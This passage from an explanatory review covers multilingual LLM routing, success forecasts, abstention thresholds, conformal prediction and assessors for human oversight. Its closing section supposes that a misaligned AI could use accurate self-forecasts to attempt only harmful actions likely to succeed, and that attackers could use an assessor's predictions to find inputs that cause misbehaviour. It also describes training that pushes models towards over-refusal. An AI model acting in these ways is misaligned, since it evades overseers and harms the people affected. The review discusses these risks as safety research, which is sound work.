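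The closest match to the worked example is Llama 3.2 on topic classification. The small model was 20 points less accurate in Bangla than in English, and the larger model's advantage over it was greater in Bangla (28 points, against 18 in English). Yet the software sent the larger model 98 of the 204 Bangla questions and 100 of the 204 English ones, so the ranking barely reflected the small model's drop in accuracy.

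More often, the software sent a smaller share of questions to the stronger model in English than in any other language. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of task and model pair, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. On average, the software sent on 44% of English questions and 51% to 53% of questions in the other languages.

Hossen and colleagues also tried equal quotas, which send the same share of questions in every language to the larger model. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly in seven of the nine combinations. It rose in one of the other two and fell in the other, by less than a point each time. The quotas didn't even out accuracy across languages, since English, which had the best results, gained 1.35 points on average while the other languages lost 0.26 to 0.56.

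For two of the three model pairs, sending half the questions to the larger model also saved little time. Compared with using the larger model for every question, it saved 3.1% for Qwen3 and 0.9% for Llama 3.2. The cascade ran both models on the questions it sent on, and those questions tended to be longer than average.

### Routing before any answer in ten languages

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, tested true pre-answer routing. They translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine languages by machine and chose among eight configurations of open models. One model, Qwen3-4B, read each problem, and probes on its activations predicted whether each of the eight would solve it. The router then picked the configuration with the highest value of

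predicted success − λ × cost

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money.

The researchers trained one set of probes on 2,100 English problems and another on 2,100 problems, 210 in each of the ten languages. They also recalibrated the English probes' percentages using graded problems in all ten languages. The baseline is always using the best configuration, GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting.

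| Router | Problems solved | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best configuration | 85.9% | 0% |
| English probes | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| English probes, recalibrated | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Ten-language probes | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Ten-language probes, more weight on cost | 85.5% | 22.9% |

The first three routers in the table used a λ of 0, so cost did not affect their choices. The English probes saved 33.7% only because they often wrongly rated a cheaper configuration as the best one, which lowered accuracy by 5 points. The ten-language probes' small lead over the best configuration could be due to chance, but their cost saving is much larger than the margin of error.

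Paganelli and colleagues also tested how well probes predicted Qwen3-4B's own success, which ranged from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili. Averaged over the other nine languages, the probe trained in English had an AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.758 for probes trained in each of those languages. But its calibration error (ECE) was 0.125, compared with 0.031 for those probes. The probe trained in all ten languages reduced the error to 0.043 using no more training problems.

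A router compares forecasts for different models, so errors in the percentages can change its choice even when each probe ranks problems well. Recalibration closed only about a quarter of the gap between the English and ten-language routers, because training on ten languages also improved the rankings. The experiment covers only mathematics and its costs are estimates, but it suggests that a few hundred graded problems per language can make a large difference.

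### Learned routers and simple baselines

Recent comparisons found little difference between the many proposed ways to train a router. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. The best improved accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several methods did worse than GPT-5 alone. A commercial router, OpenRouter, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

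In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five differed by about 0.2 points on average. One of them was a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. The best router on each benchmark scored 10 to 30 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with a right answer if there is one.

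Luck could inflate the oracle's score, because with enough models one of them may guess correctly. Lu and colleagues checked this on one benchmark by taking the majority result from ten answers per model, and about 93% of the gap remained. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further training together improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average.

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which will get a particular question right. Results from *LLMRouterBench* fit this conclusion. On questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer, two of the leading routers picked one of the successful models only 23% to 25% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time. Such questions matter in a low-resource language or narrow specialty, where perhaps only one available model is competent.

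### Fields missing from the router's training

*LLM Router* (2026) reports a fairly mild test in which six routers were trained on science and technology questions, then chose models for humanities and social science questions from the same exam. They were 0.4 to 5.7 points less accurate than the same routers trained on a broad mix. The router that was most accurate after broad training dropped the most, from 91.3% to 85.6%, about level with a nearest-neighbour method. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a harder test that leaves a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, out of training. This was more difficult for routers than leaving out a single set of questions.

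In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They removed one family of questions at a time from the training data of two benchmarks and scored each router on accuracy minus a penalty for cost. A nearest-neighbour router that compared questions by meaning scored 0.662 and 0.753, no better than always using the best single model (0.662 and 0.758).

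The problem was that this router found misleading neighbours. When a question's own family was missing, about 80% of its 100 nearest neighbours came from one other family, often one with a similar topic or format. That family's results were rarely the best guide to which model to use. A text encoder that placed a Yoruba question next to its English translation could mislead a router in the same way, because the router would then choose a model based on results in English.

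Comparing questions by a language model's activations instead of by their meaning raised the scores to 0.701 and 0.773. On one of the two benchmarks, most of this improvement came from predicting cost better. When Torti and colleagues set the cost penalty to zero, no router they tested was more accurate on the missing families than the best single model.

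## Abstaining, handing over to a person, and human oversight

In some languages and fields, every available model is weak, so sending a question to a stronger one doesn't help. The software can then abstain, which means giving no answer, or defer the question to a person. Usually, the system gives its answer only if the estimated chance that it is right is above a threshold. Applying the threshold to a forecast made before answering would avoid generating answers that nobody sees. Most published tests apply it to confidence measured after answering, so the results below do too unless the text says otherwise.

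### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold usually makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports this trade-off for the decision model Jev on three tasks that involve judging answers.

| Task | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.95 | Share of cases kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an answer is right | 94.9% | 99.2% | 28% |
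| Choosing the better of two responses | 78.7% | 86.7% | 38% |
| Rating a response | 46.9% | 69.3% | 2% |

The stricter threshold removes most errors on the first task but leaves 72% of cases for someone else to handle. On the third task, it rejects nearly all the ratings, and almost a third of those it keeps are still wrong.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs k points, and abstaining scores zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays on average when

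p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The threshold for answering is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 95% if it does 19 times as much. The rule only works if the model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. At the higher threshold, a model whose estimate is 95% when its true chance is 85% will give answers it should have withheld.

### One threshold in many languages

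Du and colleagues set a threshold to give 95% accuracy in English. In Tamil, the same threshold gave double the error rate, but the share of questions accepted fell only from 85% to 80%. An operator who watched how often the system abstained would therefore have had little warning of the extra errors.

A separate threshold for each language largely restores the accuracy. Accepted answers were 93.7% accurate on average with 50 graded items per language, and 94.9% with 500. But the stricter threshold needed in Tamil cut the share of answers accepted to 60%. More graded items can't recover that loss, because confidence also separates right from wrong answers less well in Tamil.

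In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that software using a single confidence threshold can act on a request in one language but defer the same request in another, even when the model classifies both correctly. Three commercial decision models sorted 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, into 59 types. The software acted on a result if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise deferred the request to a person. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

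| GPT-6 Luna | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled automatically | 59% | 36% |
| Requests deferred although the model was right | 22% | 32% |

The software made errors on at most 8.2% of the requests it handled in any language, with any of the three models, so speakers of other languages mainly faced delays. A well-calibrated model should be less confident in a language where it is less accurate, so calibration error (ECE) didn't reveal the problem in GPT-6 Luna.

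Lower accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference. Even on requests that a model got right in both languages, the software handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate, the share handled in English was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages.

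The same threshold can be too strict for one task and too lax for another. On a task of judging how one sentence relates to another, the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu.

A small graded sample can also make a threshold look safer than it is. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds to a 5% error rate on half of their requests. When they tested these thresholds on the other half, about half of them let through more than 5% errors. *COIN* describes a more cautious method that calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target. To show with 95% confidence that errors are below 5%, a developer would need at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, or 93 with one mistake. Finding enough graded answers could be difficult in a low-resource language.

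### Changing the language before abstaining

A system may not need to abstain if it can reason in a language it handles better. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages and analysed how to choose thresholds for abstention. Uncertainty estimates were less reliable in low-resource languages, but telling the models to reason in English closed this gap, even with the questions left in the original language. They conclude that the models mostly understand the questions but have trouble writing the reasoning in those languages.

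The best method also depended on model size, with probabilities working best in smaller models and stated confidence in larger ones. A developer therefore shouldn't reuse a threshold after changing the model, the method or the language of reasoning. These estimates come after the model has reasoned, so they don't show that reasoning in English would improve a forecast made before answering.

Translating the whole request can also help. In tests by Yao and colleagues, translation into English cut the difference in automatic handling to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 0.9 threshold, although English kept a lead when every language had to meet the same error target. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained to request a translation only when its understanding of the untranslated text is unreliable. The method improved accuracy even in Yoruba and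 Zulu, which were not in the training data. The decision to translate resembles a forecast because the model has to detect that it may misunderstand the question.

### Conformal prediction and its correction for new domains

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

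1. For each graded question, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Find the cut-off that the chosen share of these scores does not exceed, with a small allowance for the new question.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is at or below the cut-off.

A system could answer when the set contains one option and defer when it contains several. The 90% guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones, so it can fail in a new language or field.

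Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, proposed a correction that needs ungraded questions from the new domain. A text encoder converts all the questions into lists of numbers, and a classifier learns to tell new questions from old ones. Graded questions that resemble the new ones then get more weight:

weight = (chance of being new ÷ chance of being old) × (number of old questions ÷ number of new questions)

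Suppose nine graded questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the target is 80%. The last four resemble the new domain, so each gets a weight of 3, while the others each get 1. Both methods add the largest weight once more to allow for the new question.

| | Ordinary method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight, with the allowance | 10 | 20 |
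| Weight needed for 80% | 8 | 16 |
| Cut-off score | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Lowest probability that keeps an option in the set | 40% | 15% |

If the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8% to the four options of a new question, the ordinary method keeps one option and the system answers. The weighted method keeps two, so the system defers.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 17 exam subjects, using graded questions from one subject to build sets for another. With the ordinary method, every model fell well short of the 90% target on some pairs of subjects, and several fell short on more than half. The weighted method raised the median for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while making the sets only modestly larger.

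The corrected guarantee has a shortfall of its own:

chance that the set contains the right answer ≥ target − shortfall

The shortfall is small if the most heavily weighted graded questions produce about the same range of scores as the new ones. This means that questions that look alike must be about equally hard for the model. Translation can break this condition, because a multilingual encoder may place a Yoruba question next to its English version even though the model gives the right option a much lower probability in Yoruba. The weights would then barely change, and the sets would miss the right answer too often.

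An encoder that separates the two languages completely causes a different failure. Few English questions would resemble the Yoruba ones, so a handful would get most of the weight, and the method would return large sets that may include every option. A set with every option contains the right answer but doesn't help anyone choose it. Lin and colleagues warn that larger sets don't mean the model has become reliable. Their experiments changed the subject of the questions but not the language.

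### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

Models can also decide for themselves whether to abstain. They might do so because they are unsure, or merely because a question looks difficult. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o first had to answer every question, and later could abstain by choosing a fifth option.

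| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The model's confidence in the first round predicted its later abstentions much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By abstaining, it avoided 229 wrong answers but missed 337 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

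To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers calculated the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added this difference to its activations or subtracted it while the model read new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

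This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal influences abstention in Gemma. But the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining, so the change they made may have acted partly on the tendency to abstain directly.

Models followed explicit thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and had been told to abstain below 46%, it still abstained about half the time. With the same wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Applying the threshold in software is more predictable than asking the model to apply it.

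The confidence signal in Gemma appeared only after the model had processed the answer options. Probes at the end of the question found almost no signal, so these results don't show that a forecast from the question alone causes abstention. If confidence does cause abstention, a model that is overconfident in Yoruba will probably answer too many Yoruba questions.

### How abstention varies by language

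In an early study, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) scored models on how often they made the correct decision, which meant answering when their answer was right and abstaining when it was wrong. When they asked the multilingual model Aya-13B for its percentage confidence on exam questions, its decisions scored 0.613 in eight high-resource languages and 0.486 in seven low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, it gave the same confidence, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

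Lower accuracy can explain part of such a fall, because a model that never abstains has a score equal to its accuracy. But if the model gives the same percentage for every answer, that percentage can't be used to find its mistakes.

In Feng and colleagues' own method, the model proposes an answer, comments on it in three related languages, and then uses the comments to decide whether to abstain. For GPT-4, this gave a score of 0.678 on exam questions in the low-resource languages, compared with 0.617 when all the comments were in English. The score in high-resource languages was still higher, at 0.785. In *CausalAbstain* (2025), Sun, Zuo and colleagues pointed out that errors and biases in the comments can lead to bad decisions, and proposed a method based on causal reasoning to deal with them.

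Further training in a language can make a model abstain more without making it better at recognising when it should. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested models in English, French and Greek on 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions that had no solution. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had trained further, one in French and one in Greek. When told that a problem might be unsolvable, each of these two models rejected more of the unsolvable problems in its added language than in English, but also more of the solvable ones.

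The researchers attribute this to a lower threshold for abstaining in the adapted language, and their other results support that explanation. A probe on the Greek model's activations scored 7.9 AUROC points lower in Greek than in English at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The Greek model also solved about as many Greek problems as the original Llama (14.7% against 14.4%), while the French model solved about half as many French problems as the original (7.4% against 15.0%).

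These models abstained during or after their reasoning, so the results are not predictions made before answering. The problems were also unsolvable in every language, so the results don't measure how much worse a model does in one language than another.

### The person's accuracy also counts

Deferring a question improves the result only if the person is more likely than the model to answer it correctly. The escalation rule for larger models applies here too, with the person's accuracy and cost in place of the larger model's:

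team accuracy = (share kept × model's accuracy on those) + (share deferred × person's accuracy on those)

The Swahili requests to GPT-6 Luna show how much this matters. The model was right on about 65% of all the requests. It deferred 64% of them and would have been right on half of those. The person's accuracies in this table are invented:

| Person's accuracy on deferred requests | Team accuracy |
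|---|---|
| 95% | 94% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 40% | 59% |

A fluent Swahili speaker could probably sort nearly all of these requests correctly. A staff member who knows only a few words of Swahili might do worse than the model, and handing requests to them would then add errors and delay.

Whether deferring to a person helps depends on their accuracy on the deferred questions, which may be harder than average. A question in Yoruba about a rare kidney disease, for example, needs someone who can read Yoruba and knows the disease, and a Yoruba-speaking nurse or a kidney specialist may have only one of those skills. In the scientific prediction test by Sehwag and colleagues, the experts were no more accurate overall than the models, so deferring every question to them would not have improved average accuracy. But the experts' feasibility ratings showed which questions they could answer, so it may be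 worth asking the person, as well as the model, to predict whether they will answer correctly.

People's forecasts of their own performance need checking too, since doctors' ratings of their own competence often bear little relation to outside measures. A hospital could record each reviewer's results by language and specialty. To measure the reviewer's own accuracy, the hospital should sometimes hide the model's suggested answer, which might influence the reviewer.

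### Directing review and limiting deployment

Forecasts for individual questions can help reviewers find more mistakes in the same amount of time. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions. It forecast a low chance of success on 200 of them and got 40% of those wrong. It forecast a high chance on the other 800 and got 10% of those wrong. A reviewer who checked 100 answers from the first group would find about 40 mistakes, compared with about 16 if they chose 100 at random from all 1,000.

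But the high-forecast group also contains 80 mistakes, and reviewers who check only low forecasts will never find them. Such mistakes are probably more common where accuracy falls but the forecast doesn't. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time checking a random sample of answers from each language and field, including answers with high forecasts. This also provides the graded answers needed to correct the forecasts.

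*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) warns that overconfident predictions caused by a language mismatch or missing evidence "may lead to unsafe automatic acceptance".

A group-level forecast can help people decide where to offer a system. A hospital might let a chatbot answer in English and French, where it has passed a graded test, and send all Yoruba questions to a person until it passes one in Yoruba. Forecasts for untested languages could help the hospital choose which to test first. They are too inaccurate to replace the test, since even methods designed for this typically miss by several points and sometimes by far more.

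Limits of this kind require the system to identify the language, dialect or field of a question. That is fairly easy for a language with its own script and much harder for a dialect of English or a question that mixes two specialties. The system could hand any question it can't confidently classify to a person.

### Assessors as an outside check

An overseer can use a separate assessor to forecast whether a model will succeed, instead of relying on the model's reports about itself. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores models and assessors in pairs. Assessors may use the question and the model's internal activity as the model reads it, but not the model's answer, so these are pre-answer forecasts. This rule is partly meant to prevent persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor.

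The researchers explain the idea with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other fails less often overall but at random. The first is safer because people know to take over at night.

PredictaBoard therefore measures the share of questions that a system can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit:

1. Sort the questions from the highest to the lowest forecast.
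2. Accept questions from the top of the list for as long as the error rate among them stays within the limit.
3. Record the share accepted, which the researchers call the predictably valid region.

Suppose that at most 10% of the answers to accepted questions may be wrong. A model with 75% accuracy and no useful assessor could not accept any questions, because it would get about 25% wrong in any group it accepted. With a perfect assessor, it could accept at least the 75% of questions that it gets right.

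Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 models, each with 12 simple assessors that read only the question. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. Some model-assessor pairs could accept a good share of questions with a 20% error rate allowed. At 10% the share dropped sharply, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every pair. When the researchers trained assessors on exam questions and tested them on reasoning tasks, the shares were smaller and different pairs performed best.

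Xiao and colleagues built stronger assessors from language models. These predictors used only the question and reached AUROCs of up to 0.78, but they were tested only within one set of English exam questions. None of these tests covers a change of language.

Even an imperfect assessor can help check a model's forecasts. If the model forecasts 85% accuracy on legal questions and the assessor forecasts 60%, an overseer can grade a sample to see which is closer. Agreement is less informative, because a model and an assessor that both learned from English results could be equally wrong about Yoruba. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has an added safety layer.

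### Forecasts distorted by training

Training can make a model sound more confident or more cautious than its accuracy justifies. Under the scoring rule above, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). If training gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, k is zero and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the model learns not to abstain. If training penalises mistakes very heavily, the model learns to decline questions that it would probably get right.

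Kumaran and colleagues gave models the same questions and found that their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers suggest that the models behave as if mistakes were more serious for some of them than for others, but leave open whether training causes this. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences, which companies use to make chatbots more helpful, makes confidence estimates less reliable.

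Grading a model's answers can reveal such a bias, and a single correction can remove it if the bias is the same everywhere. But the bias may vary by language, as it did in the adapted French and Greek models, whose extra caution was concentrated in one language.

Training can also distort forecasts if it rewards a model for each question it answers instead of deferring. High forecasts would then earn more reward, whether or not they are accurate. A reward based on the forecast's squared error, like the one in CALIBER, avoids this because accurate forecasts earn the most on average. Developers would have to keep that reward separate from how the system later uses the forecast.

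### Who benefits from better forecasts

Accurate self-forecasts would help people decide when to trust a model, but they would also make the model more capable. In the contract experiment, some models earned more once they declined more jobs. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use the same skill to attempt only the harmful actions that are likely to succeed. An overconfident system would fail more often, and its failures could alert people to the problem. Someone misusing a model could also ask it which parts of a harmful task it can do reliably.

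This argument is hypothetical, and the experiments on languages and specialist fields don't test it. A misaligned system would get little help from a forecast that it will do worse in Yoruba than in English, but more from an accurate forecast of its success on long, complex tasks. Overconfidence is also a poor safeguard, because an overconfident system's failed attempts may still cause harm.

Assessors avoid part of the problem, since an overseer can use one without showing the model the assessor's forecasts. People could still train their own assessors and misuse them. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the predictions to find inputs that make a system misbehave. They expect the overall effect to be positive, because safety researchers could use the same predictions to fix those weaknesses before release. This benefit depends on developers running the tests first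 and acting on the results.
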